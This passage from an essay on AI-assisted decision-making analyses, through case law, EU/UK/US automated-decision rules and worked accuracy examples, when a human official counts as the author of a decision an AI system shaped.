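*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 people in all. Participants read about Astra, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. It misclassified a patient, who died as a result. The participants then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

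The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the system needed her authorisation, in another she intervened only when necessary, and in a third she had no control once it was running. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were similar in the first two versions and significantly different in the third. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. The distinction between authorising and supervising, which regulators and scholars emphasise, seems to have mattered little to these readers.

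In the second experiment, 520 people read versions in which the system either met or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Violations shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but made no measurable difference to ratings of the nurse or the AI. The shift was modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and about 3 per cent for the board. The experiment changed both conditions together, so it can't show which one affected the ratings.

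Walton predicts that when nobody authored a decision, people will blame the most junior person near it. The results only partly support him. Readers held the people higher up more responsible when the system was badly designed, but they didn't hold the nurse who used it any less responsible.

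## How the law decides whether a human made the decision

Long before AI systems could draft decisions, judges had to work out whether an official had really made one. When a statute gives a power to a particular office-holder, she generally has to exercise it herself unless she has properly delegated it. McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants rests on much the same idea. Newer laws on automated decisions instead aim to protect the applicant or borrower affected, and several apply only if no human took a real part in the decision.

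### The one who decides must hear

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without reading the evidence or their briefs, that an acting secretary had heard the oral argument, and that he knew only what he had learned from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if the allegations were true. The statute entitled the agencies to a full hearing, and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that this meant "the one who decides must hear."

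Hughes allowed the Secretary to miss the testimony and have assistants collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but required him to consider and appraise it himself. By analogy, the flood official may let a system summarise forty years of river records. But if residents have a right to a hearing, she can't approve plan B just because the system ranked it first.

The rule proved hard to enforce. The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record and read the agencies' briefs. In 1941, when the dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, the justices said that nobody should have questioned him about his reasoning, any more than one would question a judge. American courts now generally presume that officials considered what they had to, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. An official who signs an AI's recommendation unread may therefore break the rule in *Morgan*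 and never have to admit it in court. McDonald's email gave McMahon unusually direct evidence.

A related rule forbids officials to act under dictation, which means letting somebody else settle a matter that the law left to them. In the English case *H. Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to turn down such requests unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The judge quashed the refusal because the housing minister, by following this policy, had handed the decision to his colleague, though he could lawfully have given his colleague's opinion great weight.

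An official whose policy is to approve whatever the system ranks first seems to be in the same position. A ranking has no authority over the official, but the agriculture minister hadn't given the housing minister any orders either. The fault lay in the policy, under which the company would have lost whatever the housing minister himself thought about the gravel. The bar on dictation is the closest rule in older law to the tracking criterion, and its reasoning doesn't depend on the adviser being human.

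### A letter with no decision behind it

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum plus interest. An officer typed some details into a computer, which produced a standard letter that the officer didn't check before it went out. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, which it described as including the interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office told him that he still owed interest because nobody there had decided to waive it.

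In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that no one had reached. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that machines could produce complex decisions without human thought.

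The majority's view seems right about authorship, since nobody had chosen to waive the interest, just as the official who typed 2 instead of 3 had not chosen plan B. It is much less attractive as a rule about which letters bind the government, because an agency could keep the results it likes and disown the others. Legislators can avoid this problem by assigning the decision to someone. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the minister's own, which makes the minister accountable for the decision without making the minister its author.

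The requirement of a mental process is also easy to meet. A letter whose content nobody thought about fails it, but an official who glances at plan B for four seconds and clicks "approve" meets it, because the official has reached a conclusion and expressed it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It wouldn't cover the choice between a basin and a river wall, but it could cover a refusal to pay for one family's flood doors. European regulators adopted guidance in 2017 under which an organisation can't avoid the article through a token human gesture, such as having somebody click a button, even if the decision is then not literally "solely" automated.

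The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to banks. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

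The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank may not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to explain. Under the ruling, a decision can therefore occur before the person who officially makes it has looked at the case.

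The judges relied on a finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". This shows only how often the bank's decisions agreed with the score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, and its staff would have refused 95 of those 98 on the basis of income and debts alone. The score would then have changed only three decisions. A court that wants to protect borrowers can still reasonably treat the score as decisive, because borrowers cannot find out what the staff would have done without it.

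In a 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a firm actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The judges thus distinguished an intelligible explanation of the result from the computation behind it, much as the understanding criterion does. But the right belongs to the person affected by the decision, so the bank employee who signs the refusal may still not know the reasons.

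### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates people's ability to intervene in a decision rather than whether it was automated. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, lending and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

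These are most of the conditions for an effective veto, although Article 14 doesn't specify how much time the overseer should have. A town could comply with it and still employ an official who never considers rejecting anything. The article comes closer to requiring actual judgment when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

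Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, but did not change the human oversight requirements. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

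### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations are now allowed to make more decisions this way, but they must tell people about significant ones and let them contest the result and get human intervention.

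The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes human involvement meaningful in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* It says the person involved should review the decision while she can still affect it, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These conditions apply to each decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Organisations should also keep a record of what the human did.

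The draft guidance also covers people who contribute before any particular case comes up. Designing a system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer can't change what happens to a specific person. But if a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO treats each acceptance or refusal as the human's decision, even though software applies the rule. The distinction depends on whether the system evaluates the person or merely carries out an instruction.

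This distinction fits the earlier case of the official who tells the system to build whatever protects the most homes, since she is the author of that rule. But many systems fall somewhere in between. Cigna's software compared each medical test with a fixed list of diagnoses, which looks more like applying a card policy than judging a borrower's character. By the ICO's reasoning, the refusals might be human decisions, made by the people who approved the list rather than the doctors who signed in batches.

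The ICO applied its test to recruitment in findings published in March 2026. Most of the employers it contacted thought their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers looked at applicants' scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications to get through often paid little attention to applicants with low scores.

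In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. In another example, it counts the decisions as human because a recruiter reviews every applicant's score and answers, and can also consult their CVs, before deciding whom to reject.

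So one manager can make both human and automated decisions in the same afternoon. Suppose 20 applicants are green, 30 are amber and 50 are red, and she properly considers all the green ones and ten of the amber ones. By the ICO's reasoning, she has made 30 human decisions and approved 70 automated ones. An employer who reported only that a trained manager with full authority handled all 100 applications would describe her veto accurately but misrepresent how many applications she properly considered.

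Counting by applicant still leaves out how the tool limits the manager's options, even when she chooses carefully among the green applicants. If she compares two green applications and picks Anna over Ben, that choice is hers. But if the tool marked Carla red, the manager did not pick Anna over Carla in the same sense, because the tool had already removed Carla from serious consideration.

Employers who find that they are rubber-stamping can either give every applicant meaningful human consideration or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may become common. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

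### California's three conditions

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a system does this if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, a reviewer must:

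- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A decision is automated if any one of these conditions isn't met, so the second condition excludes a reviewer who has full authority but never uses it. Critics of an earlier draft still feared that companies would do only the bare minimum, and asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of official replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency said the addition was unnecessary because analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it. It also confirmed that a reviewer doesn't have to examine all the available information.

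By this standard, Cigna's doctors would fail because they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, even if they knew what the software's flags meant and could have refused to sign. An official who studies an application for an hour would pass. Apparently she would pass even if she then followed the system's recommendation only because the system had made it, since she would have analyzed the application and had the authority to act on her analysis.

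### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado's new law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it can apply even when a human has decided with great care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. A system does so if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. Coverage therefore depends on how much the AI did, rather than on how little the human did, as in California. Colorado's test suits joint decisions because both the human and the AI may have made a real difference.

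The state's attorney general has authority to clarify the phrase. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards. Under Standard 1, an output could count even if other factors mattered more, as long as it was more than trifling or incidental. Under Standard 2, an output might not count if independent information played a significantly larger role.

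In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. An effect of that size could lead to different outcomes under the two standards. If a Colorado landlord's tool had such an effect, it would probably be more than trifling under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the landlord could argue that the rest of the file played a much larger role, even though the tool changed the result for roughly one applicant in eighteen.

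Both standards presume that an output about somebody materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision is consistent with it, unless the organisation can produce evidence to the contrary. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the right answer will often agree with an accurate tool, so the presumption also applies to her decisions.

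Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption only determines who has to provide the evidence. The organisation can do this much more easily than a rejected tenant, because it can keep records of how its staff work. The quality of the rebuttal evidence matters more. Standard 1 mentions a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output, which is strong evidence. Under Standard 2, the organisation can instead show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the result, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. A decision-maker could meet all of these conditions after the tool's output had already determined her decision.

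According to Crenshaw, the department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. That brings Colorado closer to California, because careful human review can now take a system outside the law's scope in both states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had earlier asked for an even simpler test, under which the human must have the practical ability to override the output but need not routinely do so. Not requiring frequent overrides is sensible, but an official who approves every recommendation unread may well pass this test. EPIC, a privacy organisation, complained in October that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

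### A second decision by someone else

Coloradans can also ask for what the statute calls meaningful human review when a covered system has helped to turn them down, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. She must also not "default to the system output", which is the closest any of the new laws comes to a ban on deference.

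The review is a new decision, so it doesn't settle who made the original one. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require, where feasible, an independent reviewer who did not make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Managers could not steer or retaliate against the reviewer, and she could not use automated decision tools to help her. She would have to give reasons specific to the evidence rather than repeat the system's general logic. The company would keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available to her and her written justification.

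Two details of the draft are weaker. It treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a reviewer who reversed decisions at random would also produce full reversals. The other weak detail is an example in which a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but she doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. She has judged that the software followed its rule, but whoever set the threshold had already decided that people below it would not get a card.

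Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado act's new duties, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation before enforcing them. Courts may therefore take years to settle what "default to the system output" means.

### Who wrote it and who invented it

In copyright law, an author is someone who supplies the original expression in a work, such as its words or the lines of a drawing. A person can make every decision about what to do with a text and still not be its author in this sense.

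The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing an AI system he called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that US copyright law requires a human author. The judges pointed out that the statute measures the length of many copyrights by the author's lifetime and lets an author's family inherit certain rights, and neither provision makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

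That case didn't settle how much a human has to contribute, because Thaler had listed no human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) that, with current systems, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how to express it. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change this, since the user is still accepting the system's interpretation. In 2023, the office had refused to register a picture that Jason Allen said he had made using at least 624 prompts, because he would not disclaim the parts the AI had generated.

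Picking one image from a large batch doesn't make someone its author either. But a person can own the copyright in a creative arrangement of several AI outputs, or in her own changes to them. In 2023, the Copyright Office protected the text of Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and her arrangement of its words and pictures as her own expression, but not the individual pictures, which she had generated with AI.

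The flood official could therefore be the sole author of the choice to dig the basin and still own no copyright in the page that describes it. Likewise, the children's author chose a lonely-looking dragon, but the illustrator was the first owner of the copyright in the picture. If an AI system draws the dragon, the picture may have no copyright at all.

Under patent law, an inventor is a person who conceived the invention, which means she formed in her mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted that a company's scientists had conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before outside researchers' tests confirmed that it worked. Inventors therefore don't need to know that their idea will work. In another case that Thaler brought, the same court held in 2022 that only a human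 can be an inventor.

In November 2025 the US patent office withdrew all of its February 2024 guidance on inventions produced with AI. That guidance had borrowed a test for joint inventors and required a human to make a significant contribution to the invention. Merely recognising the value of an AI's output was not necessarily enough. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the test for joint inventors only when more than one human is involved. A person who works alone with an AI is an inventor if she meets the ordinary standard of conception.

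Suppose an AI system designs fifty molecules and a research director picks one to test on patients. The decision to test that molecule is hers if she compared the candidates and had reasons for choosing it. It is much less clear whether she conceived the molecule, because the system produced its complete structure and she first learned of it by reading the list. This difficulty remains even if the system is called a tool, because a tool such as a microscope doesn't normally produce a finished invention. Until courts consider such cases, the new guidance leaves open how far an inventor can form the required idea by understanding and adopting one that an AI proposed.

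### The legal tests and the five criteria

The table compares what each legal test requires with the five criteria. "Partly" means the test covers only part of the criterion or something close to it.

| Legal test | Counterfactual dependence | Unaided ability | Understanding of the rationale | Effective veto | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | No | No | Partly: must appraise the evidence | No | Partly: the appraisal must be the official's own |
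| Bar on dictation | No | No | No | Partly: must be free to disagree | Partly: the official's own view must count |
| *Pintarich* | No | No | No | No | Partly: someone must have reached the conclusion |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Partly: reliance on the score | No | No | Partly: authority and competence to change the result | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | Partly: the system's limits and output | Partly: no set amount of time | No |
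| UK Article 22A with draft guidance | Partly: must be able to affect the result | No | Partly: the system's logic and the relevant data | Yes | No |
| California | No | No | Partly: the output and relevant information | Yes | No |
| Colorado, material influence | Yes, but on the AI's output | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado, meaningful human review | Partly: must be able to change the result | Partly: draft rule bars AI help | Partly: the main factors behind the output | Yes | Partly: no defaulting to the output |
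| US copyright | No | No, but must supply the expression | No | No | No |
| US patents | No | No, but must conceive the invention | Partly: a definite idea of the whole invention | No | No |

The newer laws focus on the veto and on what the reviewer looked at, probably because an organisation can document both. The reviewer's reasons are harder to prove, and the Supreme Court's refusal in 1941 to let anyone question the Secretary of Agriculture suggests that judges may not want to examine them.

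None of the tests requires a person to be able to produce the options herself in order to count as having made the decision. Copyright and patent law concern what a person actually contributed, so they aren't exceptions. The former hydraulic engineer could have designed the basin but approved the system's design without opening it, and so neither wrote the plan nor invented anything.

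## Where the criteria contradict one another

The five criteria can give different answers about the same decision. In each version of the flood case below, the town ends up with plan B, the basin. In all but one, the official is a former engineer who could have drawn up acceptable plans herself.

- Coin toss: she has an afternoon and the complete file but doesn't open it. She tosses a coin twice and enters the plan it picks.
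- Five-second approval: the file arrives five seconds before the deadline. She could click on any of the four plans, and clicks on B because the system ranked it first.
- Informed agreement: she spends the afternoon on the plans and picks B, as the system recommended, because it protects the most homes.
- Questioning official: she has no engineering background and could not have devised any plan. She asks what each one would mean for the hospital, changes the weights the system gives to homes and shops, and picks B from the new ranking.
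- Backup AI: she studies the plans and picks B for the sake of the homes, but a second system, which she doesn't know about, would have ordered the basin whatever she picked.
- Proxy: a system that predicts her choices exactly orders the basin before she has seen the file.

The last column shows whether the choice of B over the other plans seems to be hers.

| Case | Dependence | Unaided ability | Understanding | Effective veto | Tracking | Did she choose B? |
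|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Five-second approval | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Informed agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questioning official | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Some entries are disputable. For example, someone who counts the backup AI as part of the process that produced the basin would enter "no" for tracking in that case.

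No two criteria agree in all six cases. In the coin toss, dependence, ability and the veto give one result, while understanding and tracking give another, which accounts for six of the ten pairs. The veto differs from both dependence and ability in the five-second approval. Dependence differs from ability in the case of the questioning official, and understanding differs from tracking in the case of the proxy.

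Anyone who meets the veto criterion also meets the dependence criterion, because someone who can stop the basin can change whether the town builds it. The official who had five seconds meets only the dependence criterion, since she could have clicked on another plan but had no time to find out whether she should.

### When more influence means more mistakes

The sharpest conflict is between giving the official influence and getting the right answers. Suppose the applications for flood doors have correct answers, yes or no, and that the system gets 95 per cent of them right and she gets 80 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely than usual to be wrong about an application that the system gets wrong. Out of 1,000 applications, one would expect:

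- both to be right on 760 (0.95 × 0.80)
- only the system to be right on 190 (0.95 × 0.20)
- only the official to be right on 40 (0.05 × 0.80)
- both to be wrong on 10 (0.05 × 0.20).

She and the system disagree on 230 applications (23 per cent), and the system is right on 190 of them (roughly 83 per cent). If she can't tell which 190, then a hundred overrides picked at random from the disagreements would correct about 17 errors and introduce about 83.

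| What she does when they disagree | Answers she changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 95% |
| Overrides it half the time, at random | 115 | 87.5% |
| Always overrides it | 230 | 80% |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 40 | 99% |

In the first three rows, the more answers she changes, the more the pair gets wrong. She has the most influence when she always overrides the system, but then the town gains nothing from having it. A town that used dependence as its test of authorship, and rewarded officials for passing it, would be rewarding mistakes. Douer and Meyer's entropy measure has the same problem, since it assigns a human share of 0 to someone who always follows the AI, even when that is the sensible thing to do.

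Tracking conflicts with accuracy less often. If the official works out her own answer first, it matches the system's in 770 applications, and she can approve those for her own reasons without reducing accuracy. In the other 230, the outcome can follow her view of the house or the system's answer, but not both. So an official who always follows the system could still be the author of 77 per cent of the decisions, and of a policy of deferring in the rest.

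But her work on those 770 applications doesn't change a single answer. The town would get the same 95 per cent if she approved everything unread, so it has a reason to give her less time or leave her out. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where bypassing the human becomes best once the AI is strong enough. People who want her to keep deciding therefore need a reason other than accuracy, such as the voters' claim to have their interests weighed by someone they chose.

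The calculation also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There is no correct answer to how many shops are worth one home, so the official loses no accuracy by deciding that herself.

### Knowing when the AI is wrong

Influence and accuracy need not conflict if the official knows when the system is wrong. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, she would change only 40 answers and raise accuracy to 99 per cent.

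A person can be less accurate than an AI and still improve on its decisions. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider pairs who never depart from an answer they share. They prove that if the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair does better than the AI alone if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it.

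Suppose the official knows that a new road embankment sends water into certain streets and that the system's maps predate it. She overrides the system only when they disagree about a house in one of those streets. If those streets contain 30 of the system's 40 correctable errors and 19 of the 190 applications that it alone gets right, accuracy rises from 95 to 96.1 per cent. In general, overriding the system on a warning sign raises accuracy only if the sign is more than 4.75 times (190 ÷ 40) as common among the 40 as among the 190.

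Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven sets of results in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The last column of this table comes from their counts:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | How often the AI was wrong when overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
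| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians working alone. Clinicians using the AI overrode it wrongly more often than rightly and did worse than the AI alone. In the other three tasks, the AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians working alone, and clinicians using it did better than either alone.

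In Campagner and colleagues' bleeding-risk videos, the clinicians' main problem was overriding the AI too often. Those who started with a wrong answer kept it 63 per cent of the time when the AI was right, while those who started with the right answer gave it up only 15 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. These counts fit that explanation better than the paper's suggestion that a dominant AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

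Real judges can have the same problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent did better. The study found some evidence that these judges were less likely to overreact to striking events and made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Knowledge of the embankment would be an example of such information.

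When people have no such information, it is hard to tell which cases they should decide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions on subjects such as factual claims, long documents and deception. The model alone was right on 68.9 per cent of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent, so always choosing correctly between them would have given 77.8 per cent. The best rule the researchers found for choosing, based on how confident each was, gave 69.3 per cent, a gain over the model alone too small to distinguish from chance.

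The assumption of independent errors matters too. If the official erred on every application that the system got wrong, she could never correct it, and even perfect judgment about when to override would leave accuracy at 95 per cent. If they never erred on the same application, such judgment could raise accuracy to 100 per cent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI assistance can leave a person's accuracy unchanged while making her errors more like the AI's. The official might then seem as competent as before but be less useful as a check. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that a pair can outperform both members only under strict conditions on how their errors are related, and that current models don't naturally meet these conditions in forecasting.

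### Following a proof, stopping a plan and having the skill

A person can understand something she could never have come up with. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers takes a minute to follow. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. A student who follows this believes the conclusion for the right reason, and the belief is her own, even though the proof is Euclid's and she might never have found it in a lifetime of trying.

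The comparison favours understanding over ability as a test of authorship, but a flood plan isn't justified in the same way as a proof. A sound proof settles the question even if somebody later finds a shorter one. The case for the basin depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so a better plan that nobody mentioned would undermine it. The questioning official can follow the whole argument for B over A, C and D without knowing that the town could move the houses.

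A veto requires less understanding than a choice does, because one fault is enough to reject a plan. Suppose the town treasurer must block any plan that costs more than 10 million dollars. She has the budget, the time and the training to do this well, so her veto is effective against overspending. But she may not know why the basin is better than new drains. If she lets plan B through, she is the author of the decision that the town can afford it, but somebody else chose the basin. A town could give such vetoes to a dozen people, including the treasurer, the lawyer and the ecologist, even if none of them had compared the plans.

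People are often able to make a decision but have no influence on it, and ability alone doesn't amount to authorship. The county engineer could have drawn up all four plans, but if nobody asked him, he played no part in the decision. The experiment by Xu and colleagues is a less obvious example. People were better than the model at some things, such as noticing attempts to manipulate someone, but the combined systems used the model's answer for roughly 93 to 99 per cent of the questions. The people's skill could have corrected some errors, but it had almost no effect on the results.

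### Four ways to combine the criteria

If the criteria conflict, one response is to require all of them. Medical journals use a rule of this kind, under which the author of a paper must contribute to the research, help draft the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for the work. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) think a language model arguably meets the first two criteria but not the others.

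Such a rule can leave a piece of work with no author. Suppose a researcher has a model analyse the data and write the paper, then checks it, approves it and takes responsibility for it. The model meets two of the four criteria and the researcher meets the other two, so neither is an author. In the flood case, only the informed agreement would meet all five criteria. The rule would exclude the questioning official for not being an engineer, and the official with the backup AI because of a program she had never heard of.

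Requiring a person to meet only one of the five criteria is far too lenient. All six officials would pass, including the one whose proxy never asked her, and so would the county engineer who never saw the file. The rule is useful only for excluding people, since someone who meets none of the criteria almost certainly didn't make the decision.

Weighing the criteria looks more promising. With one point for each, the coin toss and the backup AI both score 3, although only the second official chose B. Giving two points each to understanding and tracking fixes this:

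| Case | Equal weights | Double weight for understanding and tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 3 | 3 |
| Five-second approval | 2 | 2 |
| Informed agreement | 5 | 7 |
| Questioning official | 4 | 6 |
| Backup AI | 3 | 5 |
| Proxy | 2 | 3 |

A pass mark of 4 now gives the right verdict in all six cases, but no set of weights can also give the right verdict in a seventh. In this case, the official has studied the plans and understands them but hasn't made up her mind. The proxy predicts that she will pick B and orders the basin. She has the ability and the understanding, and the outcome tracks her reasons, but nothing she did affected it and she couldn't have stopped it. The answers are the same for the official with the backup AI, so the two must get the same score, even though that official chose the basin and this one hadn't yet decided.

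The difference between them is whether the plan came from the official's own weighing of the reasons. If tracking also requires this, then tracking alone gives the right verdict in all seven cases, and the other four criteria matter only as evidence about tracking. But tracking is the hardest of the five to observe.

The remaining approach is to stop looking for a single author and ask about each stage of the decision separately. Some of the contradictions then disappear, because the criteria bear on different stages:

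| Stage | What to find out | Most relevant criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whose priorities did the plans serve? | Tracking |
| Options | Who came up with the plans, and could she have added one? | Unaided ability |
| Selection | Would another choice have got the town another plan, and why did she prefer B? | Dependence, understanding, tracking |
| Approval | Could she have stopped it? | Effective veto |

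The questioning official set the goals when she changed the weights, and she selected and approved the plan, but the system supplied the options. This describes her part better than a score of 4 or 6 does.

Real projects divide decisions in this way. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research programme in which humans set the scientific question, the design constraints and the computing budget. An AI agent chose every hypothesis, wrote the code and interpreted the results. When progress stalled, the humans told it to prioritise structural innovation over adjusting settings, but did not choose a new direction for it. The humans authored the goals but not each experiment. The split is different in the *Atria Dawn* records, where AI proposed most of the methods and humans usually chose among them.

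A critic could say that this approach avoids the question. Residents who ask who decided to flood the farm want a name, and dividing the decision into four stages lets everyone involved point to somebody else's stage. The stages also affect one another, since whoever lists the options can determine the selection by leaving out the best alternatives.

The residents' question usually concerns one stage, though the critic is right that a list of stages can become an excuse. They may be asking about selection (why the town preferred the basin to the wall) or about options (why nobody considered moving the houses). People seem to distinguish between stages when they assign blame. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, when one party set only the goal and the other chose the hacking and carried it out, participants put more blame on the second, whether it was the human or the AI.

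### Credit, blame and official authority

A single test of authorship would still not settle who deserves credit or blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that credit and blame have different requirements. A person can deserve blame for carelessness even if she intended no harm, but to deserve credit she must have put in effort, shown some talent or made a sacrifice. Using AI can therefore reduce the credit she deserves for a good result without reducing the blame she deserves for a bad one.

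This asymmetry between credit and blame is familiar from everyday life. A driver gets no praise for reaching work without hitting anyone, but if she hits someone while reading her phone, she can't excuse herself by saying that driving takes little skill. Likewise, an official who approves plan B in five seconds when she has all afternoon deserves little credit if the basin saves the town, but she may deserve a lot of blame if it floods a hospital clearly marked in the file.

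Porsdam Mann and colleagues also warn of "achievement gaps", good results that no human can claim credit for. Someone whose job changes from writing reports to checking an AI's reports may have fewer chances to excel but be just as open to blame.

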